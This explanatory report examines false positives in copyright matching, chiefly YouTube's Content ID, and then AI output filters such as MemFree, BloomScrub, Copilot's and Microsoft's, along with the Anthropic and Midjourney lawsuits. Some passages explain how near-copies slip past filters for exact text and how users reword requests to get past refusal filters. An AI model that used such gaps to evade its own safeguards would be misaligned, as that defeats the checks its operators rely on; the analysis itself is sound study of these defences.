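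A fingerprint could not have prevented this, because if the database lists MediaMuv as a song's owner, the software will correctly find the song in a video and send the money to MediaMuv. YouTube says it cannot determine who really holds a copyright. It relies partly on limiting who can use Content ID. MediaMuv was not a direct member, but TorrentFreak explains that it worked through a trusted company that was.

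It is unclear how much false ownership contributed to the errors in the audit. In their abstract, Bechtold and colleagues blamed the wrongful claims on "copyright trolls". In the later draft, they suspect only one claimant of systematically asserting rights it did not have, and it appears in 81 of the 417 claims on old classical music, about a fifth. Most of the claims therefore need another explanation, unless the researchers missed other such claimants.

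Keeping small labels out of Content ID leaves their recordings unprotected, but letting everyone in would lead to more false claims. YouTube's public web form, which any copyright owner can use to request a removal, suggests how serious this could be. In the second half of 2023, YouTube judged that over 6 per cent of the videos named in these requests were targets of likely false ownership claims, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools. False references in Content ID could do more damage, because each can affect thousands of videos, compared with a handful for a false request.

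Arnórsson and colleagues suggest separating detection from remedies. More owners could use the matching system to find their work, but YouTube would demand stronger proof before letting them block a video or take its revenue. Someone who falsely claimed a song would learn where it appears but would not automatically earn anything from it.

### Copyright that has expired

Some references are right when the owner supplies them but become wrong later. Disney's cartoon *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain in the US on 1 January 2024. That day, the YouTuber Quinton Reviews uploaded two copies, the original and a modern restoration. Tubefilter (2024) reports that both drew copyright claims, and that one drew a further claim from Disney's music division over the soundtrack. All three claims appear to have been automatic. Content ID had recognised the film correctly but used a reference that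 was out of date.

According to the audit, YouTube does not require owners to enter an expiry date, so a reference stays active until the owner withdraws it or YouTube removes it. Most corrections depend on an uploader disputing a claim. When the voice actor Brock Baker uploaded the cartoon with his own comic dialogue, Disney claimed that version too. The Disney news site Inside the Magic reported that Disney later dropped the claim.

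A single expiry date would not solve the problem, because copyright can end at different times in different countries. Techdirt noted that YouTube was still blocking *Steamboat Willie* in some places, including the EU. An EU rule should have ended protection there when it ended in the US, but a German court had decided that an 1892 treaty with the US took precedence.

The third sample in the audit shows how often the country settings are wrong. Shostakovich's music is in copyright in the EU until 2045. In the US, his First Symphony, published in 1927, is free, while his Fifth, published in 1939, is not. A correct claim on the First Symphony would cover the EU and leave out the US. Yet about half of the claims on works free in the US covered the US anyway. The share was not much higher for works still in copyright there, at 62 per cent (654 of 1,055).

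When the researchers compared works by the same composer, the difference shrank to between 6 and 9 percentage points. Claimants seem to choose countries for a composer's whole catalogue instead of checking each work. The fingerprint did not cause this, because the researchers had already excluded claims that named the wrong composition.

Checking each work would be laborious. For a composition published between 1923 and 1963, the length of US copyright depends on the date of first publication, the copyright notice, whether the owner renewed in time and sometimes the composer's nationality. The researchers had to estimate it, using publication dates, notes in a public archive of scores and a language model with web search. The three methods gave broadly similar results.

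### Uses that are lawful without permission

Even with accurate and current rights data, matching systems would still make some errors because a match doesn't identify the purpose of a use. A critic who plays ten seconds of a song to discuss it and a fan who uploads the same ten seconds produce the same match, but the law in many countries treats them differently. In the US, fair use can allow people to use a work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching or news reporting. The EU recognises narrower exceptions, including quotation and parody.

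In January 2020, New York University's law school posted a video of a panel about how experts judge whether two songs are similar. The speakers had taken opposite sides in the lawsuit over the song "Blurred Lines", and they played parts of the songs they were discussing. Content ID flagged the video. EFF reports that the school's intellectual property experts were certain the video was lawful but could not work out whether the school might lose its channel if a challenge failed. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

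US judges consider four factors when they decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, the kind of work it draws on, how much it takes and how it affects the market for the original. A fingerprint can help only with the third, by measuring how long the match lasts. YouTube's *Frequently asked questions about fair use* accepts that automated systems "can't decide fair use", which it describes as a subjective decision for the courts. Content ID nevertheless applies the claimant's chosen penalty before anyone has considered whether the use is fair.

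Licences create a similar problem. EFF notes that a video maker who has paid to use a song will still get a match, because Content ID compares the upload with the database regardless of any private agreement with the rightsholder.

It is not known how often matching systems penalise lawful uses. The audit did not consider fair use, and playing a song over a blank screen does not give it a new purpose. In *This Video is Unavailable*, Erickson and Kretschmer (2018) followed 1,839 music parodies on YouTube to study how copyright owners responded, but the automated and opaque systems for detecting and removing content made the owners' behaviour hard to interpret. When a parody disappears, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the copyright owner objected to it or a program matched the music.

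### What automated notices got wrong

An older study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), allows a rough comparison of these causes. It covers notices that copyright owners and their agents sent to online services, most of them requests for Google to remove links from its search results. Legal researchers examined by hand a random sample drawn from 108 million removal requests made over six months. All the requests in the sample appeared to be automated. Google helped fund the study, but Urban and her colleagues say no funder influenced the work or reviewed the results before publication.

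Nearly 30 per cent of the requests were questionable. In about 4 per cent of requests, the material did not match the work that the sender named, which implies roughly 4.5 million such errors in the full set. These mismatches made up at most about a seventh of the questionable requests. Another 15 per cent raised doubts about whether the sender had identified the work or the allegedly infringing material clearly enough, and about 7 per cent raised a question of fair use. Some senders had not updated their software and were still targeting websites that had closed.

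A "questionable" request, such as one that raises a fair use question, may still be valid. These programs also searched the web for possible copies, so their errors may differ from those of Content ID. But as in the cases above, other problems outnumbered mismatches.

Requests sent by people were no more reliable than automated ones. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70 per cent raised serious questions about their validity. One person sent 53 per cent of the requests, all of them probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the share falls to about 36 per cent, only slightly above the automated rate. In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Karaganis argued that the real problem with automation was volume, which had made meaningful human review difficult or impossible. Google was acting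 on 97.5 per cent of requests at the time.

### What is the equivalent of a bad reference in a classifier?

An output classifier can learn the same mistake as the wrong entry for the Colombian cartoon, even though it has no list of known works. The mistake can come from its training examples or from the written rule people followed to label them. These two sources have different effects.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to block praise of criminal organisations, and the training data include 200 cartoons of police violence. For simplicity, suppose the score for a new cartoon of this kind equals the share of those 200 labelled "forbidden", and the operator blocks anything above 50 per cent. If careless labellers wrongly mark 10 of the 200 as forbidden, the score is 5 per cent and the new cartoon gets through. But if the written rule says that any picture of uniformed men beating someone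 counts as praise, careful labellers will mark all 200 as forbidden, and the classifier will block every new cartoon of this kind.

Real classifiers do not average their examples so neatly. If the training data contain only one picture of a particular kind, a wrong label on it can matter a great deal. For common subjects, though, scattered mistakes tend to cancel out, which does not happen in a reference database. One wrong entry was enough to remove the Colombian cartoon, however many correct entries the database held.

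A badly written rule is therefore the closer equivalent of a bad reference, because it produces the same error every time the subject comes up. It would also affect more content than Meta's wrong entry, which affected copies of one picture, because it would apply to new cartoons that look nothing like that picture. Having two people label each example would not help much, since both would follow the same instructions, and their agreement might make the labels look more reliable than they are.

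Finding the cause is harder with a classifier. All 215 appeals in the Colombian case concerned the same database entry, so Meta could detect the problem by counting successful appeals for each entry. A classifier's mistakes can't be traced to a shared entry, so someone has to read the blocked outputs, notice that many are cartoons about the police, and work out which instruction or group of examples is responsible.

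The error is also harder to correct in a classifier. When YouTube deletes a bad reference, it can release every claim that came from it without changing how it treats other works. Deleting a bad training example has no effect until the developer retrains the classifier. Retraining may change the scores of unrelated outputs, so the developer has to test the whole classifier again. Raising the score needed to block an output would let more cartoons through, but also more real praise of criminal organisations. An "ignore" list like Meta's would protect copies of one harmless cartoon but would do little when a model draws a different one each time.

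The exception is a classifier that is itself a language model and reads the written rule whenever it checks an output. Its operator can correct a bad sentence in the rule without retraining, which is almost as quick as deleting a reference. But the new sentence applies to everything the rule covers, so the operator also needs to test it on outputs that the old version handled correctly.

A classifier can also use information that a fingerprint does not capture. If the operator includes the user's request in the input, the classifier can take into account that the user asked for a cartoon to accompany an article about police violence, though it cannot verify that the article exists.

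## What happened to errors when billions of items were checked?

In 2025 Content ID made 2,502,941,368 copyright claims on YouTube videos. One video can draw several claims. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51 per cent, and won 67.42 per cent of those disputes. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* takes these figures from YouTube's transparency report. Uploaders therefore overturned about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 per cent of the total.

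The rates had hardly changed since YouTube first published such figures, which TorrentFreak covered in *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* (2021). The middle row of the table comes mainly from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

| Period | Claims | Disputed | Disputes won by uploaders | Reversals as a share of claims | Reversals per day |
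|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 723 million | 3.7 million (0.51 per cent) | 60 per cent | 0.31 per cent | 12,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 billion | 12 million (0.54 per cent) | 70 per cent | 0.38 per cent | 23,000 |
| 2025 | 2.5 billion | 12.8 million (0.51 per cent) | 67 per cent | 0.35 per cent | 24,000 |

Reversals per day doubled in four years, mostly because the number of claims grew. A steady rate of reversals per claim could mean that Content ID was about as accurate in 2025 as in 2021, or that uploaders were about as willing to complain.

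### How a dispute works

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong has to persuade the claimant, the company or person who made it. Because YouTube doesn't rule on ownership or fair use, the claimant reviews both the first dispute and the appeal, as YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* explains. The process has four steps:

1. The uploader files a dispute. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the claimant does nothing, the claim lapses.
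2. If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal, in some cases only after a one-time verification. The claimant now has seven days to release the claim, let it lapse or file a formal removal request. Uploaders of blocked videos may be able to skip the first step and start here.
3. A valid removal request takes the video offline and puts a copyright strike on the channel. Several strikes can end the channel. The claimant may agree to a seven-day delay, during which the uploader can avoid the strike by cancelling the appeal or deleting the video.
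4. The uploader can answer with a counter-notification, a legal request to restore the video. The claimant then has ten US working days to show that it has taken legal action. If it doesn't, YouTube puts the video back.

Uploaders who appealed in 2025 won 75 per cent of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the claimant had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1 per cent of those led to a lawsuit.

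The last step is demanding for the uploader. According to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*, the form requires a full legal name, a physical address and a statement under penalty of perjury, and YouTube must share it with the claimant. Uploaders who don't want to give a stranger their address can pay a lawyer to file instead.

YouTube also checks counter-notifications before passing them on. It accepted fewer than a quarter of those filed against removals from the second half of 2022, according to its *Copyright Transparency Report*. Some that it rejected were plainly inadequate, such as those arguing only that the uploader had credited the copyright owner. But YouTube can also reject valid ones. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, describes how YouTube took down the musician Samantha Shokin's video, her own recording of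 a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, after a company called Media Nov Records claimed the copyright. YouTube rejected two counter-notifications from Shokin, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the company, which didn't answer. IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) reports that the company's claim was later withdrawn.

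### Who pays for the wait

Under the deadlines, a claimant can wait 37 days before it has to file a removal request, and about two weeks more after a counter-notification. The harm to the uploader depends on the type of claim and how quickly the uploader reacts.

If both sides want to earn money from the video, the advertisements keep running and YouTube holds the revenue for whoever wins. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, the company holds revenue from the first day of the claim if the uploader disputes within five days, and otherwise only from the date of the dispute.

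Suppose a video earns $50 a day for its first ten days and $5 a day after that, and a false claim arrives on the first day. An uploader who disputes the claim on day three can recover all the revenue, but one who notices it after day ten has already lost $500 to the claimant and can protect only the $5 a day still to come. YouTube has acknowledged how frustrating a wrong claim is while a video is gaining views in its first few days.

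A blocked video gets no views and earns nothing while the uploader waits. Claims also block vertical videos of one to three minutes, even when the rightsholder asked only for the revenue, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*.

The claimant has much less to do. YouTube's *Review and take action on claim issues* describes a button that reinstates every disputed claim on a video at once. Claimants have to reject appeals one at a time because each rejection starts a removal request. A claimant that ignores a dispute loses the claim but keeps any revenue it collected before YouTube began holding the money.

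### Why few disputes do not mean few errors

YouTube treats the dispute figures as good news. In its report on the second half of 2022, it says disputes are rare and the process "provides real recourse" when they happen. It attributes the lower dispute rate for automatic claims, less than half the rate for claims rightsholders make by hand, to years of tuning. EFF drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same numbers for 2021. It called the process "a confusing mess that often scares creators" into accepting the penalty, and said people who make videos for a living cannot risk their channels. One music reviewer told EFF that he accepted every claim because fighting would take months, and that he lost most or all of the direct income from his videos.

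The risk of a strike from any one dispute was small, about one in 300. In the second half of 2022, uploaders disputed roughly 4 million claims, and 13,841 failed appeals ended in a removal. Uploaders can usually avoid a strike by giving up after the first rejection, although a claimant may file a removal request at any time. But a creator whose income depends on one channel may reasonably refuse to risk a strike to recover a few dollars.

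Even lawyers found the risk hard to judge. The Engelberg Center (2020), which had organised the New York University panel on similar songs, disputed the claims on its video and explained why it had used the clips. The rightsholder rejected the dispute for several songs. Four claims remained, and three strikes could have ended the university law school's account. The center couldn't find out whether losing all four appeals would mean one strike or four, and eventually contacted YouTube through private channels. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* now states that a video can receive only one strike at a time.

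Low stakes also discourage uploaders from disputing claims. YouTube's total payments to rightsholders through Content ID rose from about $9 billion in December 2022 to about $12 billion in December 2024, a period in which the system made roughly 4.2 billion claims. That works out at about 70 cents a claim, and less if older claims were still earning. A few very valuable videos raise the average, but most claims involve little money. Uploaders contested 9.9 per cent of removals made through YouTube's public web form in 2025, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID. Part of that gap must come from the form's higher rate of abuse, but a removal also takes down the whole video and brings a strike, which gives uploaders a much stronger reason to object.

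Many uploaders deal with copyright claims by changing their videos. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, analysed 135 videos in which YouTubers complained about copyright enforcement. The creators described avoiding material that might draw a claim, and editing or deleting videos that already had one. Almost none proposed leaving YouTube. These creators were willing to complain in public, so the average uploader probably complains less.

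YouTube has been making it easier to clear a claim without disputing it. *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) reports that creators outside the European Economic Area can now do so by replacing the claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental. If the claim was wrong, the uploader has given up music they were entitled to use, and the claim appears in the statistics as undisputed.

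Errors can also be missing from a company's figures because nobody has found them. In 2026 someone used the Content ID access of Vydia, a music distributor, to claim videos by the folk singer Murphy Campbell. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports that Vydia's founder defended the company by saying that only 0.02 per cent of its more than 6 million claims had been found invalid. That is about 1,200 claims, but the figure leaves out invalid claims that nobody noticed, which could be most of them.

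### What the reversals can prove

Reversals also shouldn't all be counted as errors, because uploaders win automatically when a claimant doesn't answer. Berkowitz (2023), a small study that Arnórsson and colleagues cite, followed 29 claims. Rightsholders released eight of them, and the other 21 lapsed after 30 days. Some of the 21 may have been valid claims that nobody thought worth defending. If the same proportions held across YouTube, rightsholders would have actively released about 2.4 million claims in 2025, or 0.1 per cent of the total. With only 29 cases, the true number could easily be half that or nearly twice as high.

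*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that appeals give a good lower bound on a platform's mistakes but a poor estimate of the total, because the people who appeal are not typical. A platform that concedes a million mistakes has made at least a million. The argument works less well for Content ID, because a rightsholder who lets a claim lapse hasn't conceded a mistake. The 2.4 million releases are closer to a true minimum than the 8.7 million reversals, though a rightsholder may also release a valid claim to avoid the trouble.

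The 67 per cent success rate also can't be applied to claims that nobody disputed. *AppealMod* (2023), a field experiment on Reddit, added extra steps to the appeals process and used the text of each user's first message to predict the chance of success. Users whose predicted chance was ten percentage points higher had 40 per cent higher odds of completing the steps. A demanding process can therefore filter out weak cases and raise the success rate of those that remain. Undisputed Content ID claims are probably wrong much less often than disputed ones. But there were 2.49 billion of them in 2025, and if 1 per cent were wrong, that would be about 25 million errors, almost three times the number of recorded reversals.

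### How 0.35 per cent and 45 per cent can both be true

The audit described earlier found that Content ID wrongly claimed 45.4 per cent of free recordings of old classical music. This is compatible with YouTube's reversal rate of 0.35 per cent. The audit measured the share of harmless uploads of one difficult kind that were wrongly claimed, whereas YouTube's rate is the share of all claims that were successfully disputed, and most of those claims were on commercial music and film.

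An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose Content ID makes 100 million correct claims in a year, and people also upload 2 million free classical recordings. At the audit's rate, 908,000 of those recordings would receive a wrong claim. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the affected uploaders dispute the claim and win.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
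| Free classical recordings that draw a claim | 908,000 / 2,000,000 | 45.4 per cent |
| Claims that are wrong | 908,000 / 100,908,000 | 0.90 per cent |
| Claims that uploaders get reversed | 363,200 / 100,908,000 | 0.36 per cent |

The first result is a false positive rate for one category, and the second is a false discovery rate. YouTube publishes only the third, which depends on how many people complain. A pianist who uploads Bach every week would care about the first. A company can leave that rate very high without much effect on its overall figures.

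### How YouTube adapted to the scale

Content ID claims increased even though fewer rightsholders had access to the system. Over 9,000 partners had access in December 2022. By 2025 only 7,626 did, and 4,454 of them used it that year, while annual claims had risen from about 1.6 billion to 2.5 billion. Each active partner made about 1,500 claims a day on average. Together they accounted for 99.48 per cent of all copyright actions on YouTube, while 295,531 rightsholders used the public web form.

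YouTube regularly reviews which partners still need access to Content ID and withdraws it from some. It also expects partners to review a queue of potential claims based on uncertain matches. Many partners employ a dedicated team to run the system, which a small label could hardly afford.

The most important adaptation was probably the option to take a video's revenue instead of blocking it. In 2025 rightsholders chose this for over 90 per cent of claims. If they had blocked the videos, the same error rate would have taken millions of lawful videos offline, and far more uploaders would have had reason to dispute the claims. Because they took the revenue, most errors led to small transfers of money, which were easier for everyone to accept than blocked videos.

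It also gave rightsholders a reason to cooperate. The $12 billion they had received by the end of 2024 is many times the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that YouTube says it has spent developing and operating all its copyright tools. YouTube gives neither an exact figure nor a separate one for Content ID. A smaller platform would have to bear much of the engineering cost without comparable advertising income. The Engelberg Center concluded that if the most expensive copyright filter ever built made such mistakes, smaller sites would probably do worse.

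Revenue sharing doesn't suit every kind of claim. In August 2026, YouTube began listing privacy notices about AI-generated likenesses in the same menu as Content ID claims, according to *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026). Uploaders can dispute these notices on four grounds, but revenue sharing isn't an option, so a wrong claim blocks the video.

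### Refusals that nobody disputes

An output filter on a generative model is in a similar position, because its operator can't let instructions for making a nerve agent through and compensate someone afterwards. A false positive therefore deprives the user of the whole answer, which might give people more reason to complain than they have on YouTube.

Chatbot users will probably complain about mistaken blocks less than uploaders do. An uploader has a finished video, a notice naming the claimant, and perhaps income at stake. A chatbot user has lost half a minute and can rephrase the question, try a competitor or give up. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeated the same refusal word for word, users either escalated or stopped interacting. A separate filter may not have produced those refusals, but users would have the same choices if one had.

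Suppose a service checks 100 million harmless answers a day and wrongly stops one in a thousand, or 100,000. If one affected user in a thousand complains, the operator receives 100 complaints, or one for every million answers, and the filter looks almost perfect. If the error rate then doubles after the users most likely to complain have left, the number of complaints may not rise.

Unlike YouTube, the operator can see what the user typed next. If a reworded request succeeds, the filter may have been wrong the first time. But a nurse who explains why she needs dosage information and a person who has found a way around the filter can both leave a record of a refusal followed by an answer, so someone has to read both conversations to tell them apart.

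## When can a model's output still be checked against known works?

Models learn from existing text, code, pictures and recordings, and they sometimes reproduce part of this training data closely enough for a matching system to find the source. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers recovered almost the entire text of two in-copyright books from a commercial model, though most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less.

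A developer looking for such copies has one advantage over YouTube, which is that it has had a copy of everything its model learned from, including works by people who have never heard of the filter. YouTube's Content ID can recognise a song only if somebody has registered it, and many independent labels apparently haven't registered theirs. But the developer may not know who owns the works its model learned from, or which of them anyone is free to copy.

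### How a filter finds copied text

The usual method splits text into overlapping runs of a fixed length and looks up each run. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a filter of this kind that runs while the model generates text. Before accepting a new token (a word or piece of a word), MemFree checks whether it would complete a run of ten tokens that appears in the training data. If it would, the model has to use its next-best choice.

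Shorter runs make the method easier to follow. Suppose the protected sentence is "The lamp went out before the last train came home", each word is one token, and the filter checks runs of four. The sentence contains seven such runs, from "the lamp went out" to "last train came home". A model that has memorised the sentence begins to write it:

1. After "the lamp went", the model proposes "out". That would complete a run in the filter, so the model writes "dark" instead.
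2. The model continues with "before the last". Each new run contains "dark", so none is in the filter.
3. The model proposes "train", which would complete "before the last train". It has to write "bus" instead.
4. The model finishes with "came home", and the filter finds nothing more.

The result is "The lamp went dark before the last bus came home". It shares no run of four words with the original, but eight of its ten words are the same.

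The length of the matching run is the threshold. A shorter threshold catches more copying but also blocks more ordinary language, such as "We caught the last train".

| Length of run | "We caught the last train" | Longest exact copy that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 3 words | Stopped at "train" | 2 words |
| 4 words | Allowed | 3 words |
| 10 words | Allowed | 9 words |

Even a ten-token threshold can be too short. Ippolito and colleagues checked how many reference answers from several standard tests their filter would have affected. Among summaries of US bills, 88.6 per cent contained at least one ten-token run in the filter, often just the name of a law, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. In a Russian test, the filter would have stopped 42.9 per cent of all runs. The model's English-based vocabulary split Russian words into many pieces, so ten tokens covered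 only a short phrase. A threshold counted in tokens is therefore stricter in some languages than in others.

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of training data for every token would be too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which runs the data contain. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each run in the data, seven hash functions pick seven positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To check a new run, the program looks at that run's seven positions. If any bit is 0, the run is not in the data. If all seven are 1, the run is probably in the data. The filter never misses a run it contains, but it sometimes raises a false alarm because other runs happen to have set the same bits.

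For N runs and a false alarm rate of p, the number of bits needed is:

m = −N × ln(p) / (ln 2)²

At the 1 per cent false-positive rate that Ippolito and colleagues used, the filter needs about 9.6 bits of storage per run. Covering every ten-token run in their 800-gigabyte collection would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. They reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by storing only runs that recur, because models mostly memorise repeated text. Ten thousand checks took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

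An output of 50 tokens needs 50 checks, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per check gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. In MemFree, each false alarm rules out only one token, but a filter that blocked the whole answer after a single hit would be unusable.

Requiring a longer match makes false alarms much less likely. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a system that stores runs of 25 characters from known works and joins consecutive hits into one quotation. A quotation of 50 characters requires 26 hits in a row, which independent false alarms will almost never produce. When BloomScrub finds a long quotation, a language model rewrites it and the program checks the text again. If a long quotation remains after several attempts, the system can refuse to answer.

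### Near copies that get through

MemFree prevented nearly all exact copying. A version of the language model GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters reproduced more than 12,000 training passages word for word without MemFree, but only four with it. Those four were too rare in the training data to have been included in the Bloom filter.

But many outputs were still recognisably copies, like the sentence about the lamp and the bus. MemFree usually changed fewer than five tokens in an output of 50. To measure how much a filter for exact copies would miss, the researchers also counted close paraphrases, which raised the number of memorised passages, in the worst case doubling it. They caution that their measure of closeness can err in both directions. They also found that GitHub's filter at the time let near copies through, even in response to ordinary requests.

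BloomScrub's developers compared several defences on two collections of news articles. They gave the model the beginning of each article and looked for the longest stretch it copied from the rest.

| Defence | Longest copy, first collection | Longest copy, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 314 characters |
| Instruction to the model | 542 characters | 575 characters |
| MemFree | 73 characters | 164 characters |
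| BloomScrub | 54 characters | 50 characters |

Instructing the model did not help in the worst case. The increase in the second collection may mean little, since each figure comes from a single output. BloomScrub also barely changed the model's ability to answer questions about the articles, while MemFree reduced it slightly. Preserving this ability matters legally as well as practically, because US copyright does not protect the facts in an article.

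BloomScrub's guarantee covers only exact quotations. In the second collection, the largest total overlap between an output and its original, counting all shared runs of words, fell from 117 words to 84. The rewriting broke up the copied text but left much of its wording in place. *CopyBench* (2024), a set of tests for literal and non-literal copying, had found the same weakness in earlier defences, which reduced literal copying but did too little to reduce non-literal copying.

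Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, look for features inside the model that are associated with copyrighted passages and suppress them while the model writes. In their tests, this reduced copying without making the model less useful. But the method doesn't identify a matching work, so a user or reviewer has nothing to compare the output with.

### Filters for code, text and music

GitHub's code suggestion assistant, Copilot, has had a matching filter since June 2022. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes it as an option to block suggestions with at least 150 characters that match public code, ignoring spaces. GitHub conceded that blocking did not suit every use, and programmers can now choose to receive matching code with links to the files it matches and the name of any licence found. GitHub says some versions of Copilot offer no blocking.

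Showing programmers the source of a code suggestion avoids some of the errors that Content ID makes. Much public code is licensed for reuse on certain conditions. Unlike a rightsholder setting a penalty on YouTube, the programmer knows what the code is for and can decide whether to meet those conditions, credit the author or delete the suggestion.

GitHub now compares each Copilot suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. It says that matches typically occur in less than 1 per cent of suggestions. That could still be thousands of times the rate at which Microsoft finds known abuse images, so a smaller share of GitHub's matches should be false. But many of the matches may be lawful. The index also leaves out private code, and GitHub updates it only every few months.

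Microsoft sells a broader filter, called protected material detection, that other companies can apply to their own models' outputs. Microsoft sets a separate limit for each kind of material:

| Material | What the filter should flag | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | More than 11 words | Songs in copyright |
| News | More than 200 characters, copied or substantially similar | Articles in copyright |
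| Recipes | Stories or creative descriptions of 40 characters or more | Not the ingredients or basic steps |
| Web pages | More than 200 characters | Only webmd.com |
| Code | Matches with known GitHub repositories | Only code up to 6 April 2023 |

Eleven English words are about 60 characters, so the limit for lyrics is less than a third of the limit for news. That makes some sense, because twelve words can be most of a chorus but are a tiny part of a news article. The cut-off for code is harder to defend, because by December 2026 it was more than three and a half years old and the filter could not find anything published after the cut-off.

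Several of Microsoft's rules depend on more than length. A summary of a news article is acceptable if it is relevant to the user's question, brief, factual and clearly cited, and critiques are acceptable on similar terms. Microsoft describes the product as comparing text with a database of protected material, but that comparison cannot determine whether a summary is relevant. Microsoft does not explain in its guide whether another program makes that judgement or the written rules are more exact than the filter.

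Generated music can be checked with audio fingerprinting, as uploads are. When Universal Music and the song generator Udio settled a lawsuit in October 2025, they said Udio would add fingerprinting and filtering to its service. A fingerprint of a recording can catch output that reproduces that recording. If the output has a known melody in a new voice, the filter has to compare melodies. It then also requires correct information about which compositions are still in copyright, and the audit of Content ID found many errors on that point.

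### The lawsuit over Claude and song lyrics

In October 2023 a group of music publishers, including Concord and Universal, sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 500 songs. The two sides settled part of the dispute in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which the judge approved on 2 January 2025. Anthropic promises to keep its existing "guardrails" against infringing outputs and to apply them consistently to future models. The publishers can report failures, and Anthropic must investigate and explain in writing how it will respond. The document does not specify whether the guardrails compare outputs with a list of lyrics, classify the outputs, or do both.

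The agreement makes it easier to tighten the filter than to loosen it. Anthropic may change the guardrails only if the change does not "materially diminish" their effectiveness. Suppose the filter blocks critics who quote two lines of a song. Allowing those quotations might also let through more of the lyrics the publishers complain about, which could put Anthropic in breach. The agreement sets up no procedure for the critics.

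Running a filter also created a legal risk for Anthropic. The publishers accused it of contributing to infringement by Claude's users, and Anthropic replied that they had not shown it knew of specific infringements. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the court let the claim proceed because the publishers alleged that the guardrails, which analysed prompts and outputs, had alerted the company to copying. A developer that looks for copies may therefore find it harder to deny knowing about them.

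That risk may have shrunk since. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The following month, Anthropic said the publishers had dropped this claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

The direct infringement claim remains. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers accuse Claude of producing original lyrics, distorted versions and AI-written substitutes, and say Anthropic added guardrails only after they sued. Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. It also argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. If the agents did prompt them, those outputs show that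 Claude can produce lyrics, but they don't show how often ordinary users receive them.

A matching filter would address some of the publishers' three complaints much better than others. It can find original lyrics and some distorted versions, but a newly written substitute may share no lines with any existing song. The judge has also had trouble with the differences between outputs. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she complained at another hearing that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. She had not ruled by 24 October.

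### Characters and styles

Fingerprints of a film's frames cannot identify a character in a new scene. If a model draws Darth Vader riding a bicycle, for example, the picture will not match any frame of *Star Wars*. Detecting it requires an output classifier that can recognise the character in any pose or setting.

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney over such pictures in June 2025. In their *Complaint* (2025), the studios allege that they had asked the company at least to adopt the technical measures other AI services used. According to *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, a summary by the law firm Sterne Kessler, Midjourney already blocked prompts for nudity and hate speech but allegedly refused to add similar filters for copyright. Midjourney denies that it regurgitates training material.

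Midjourney already blocks nudity, so it can run a filter, but a copyright filter might not be as accurate. A nude picture breaks Midjourney's rule regardless of who owns it, while a picture of a character may be lawful or unlawful depending on its use. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* points out that outputs differ from the originals and from each other, so the studios will probably have to argue each alleged infringement separately, and a filter would have to resolve the same questions in seconds.

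On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure under which Midjourney must give lawyers for the studios suing it all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). In mid-October the court had not yet ruled on Midjourney's request to dismiss the claim of contributory infringement. Midjourney relies on the Supreme Court's March decision. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

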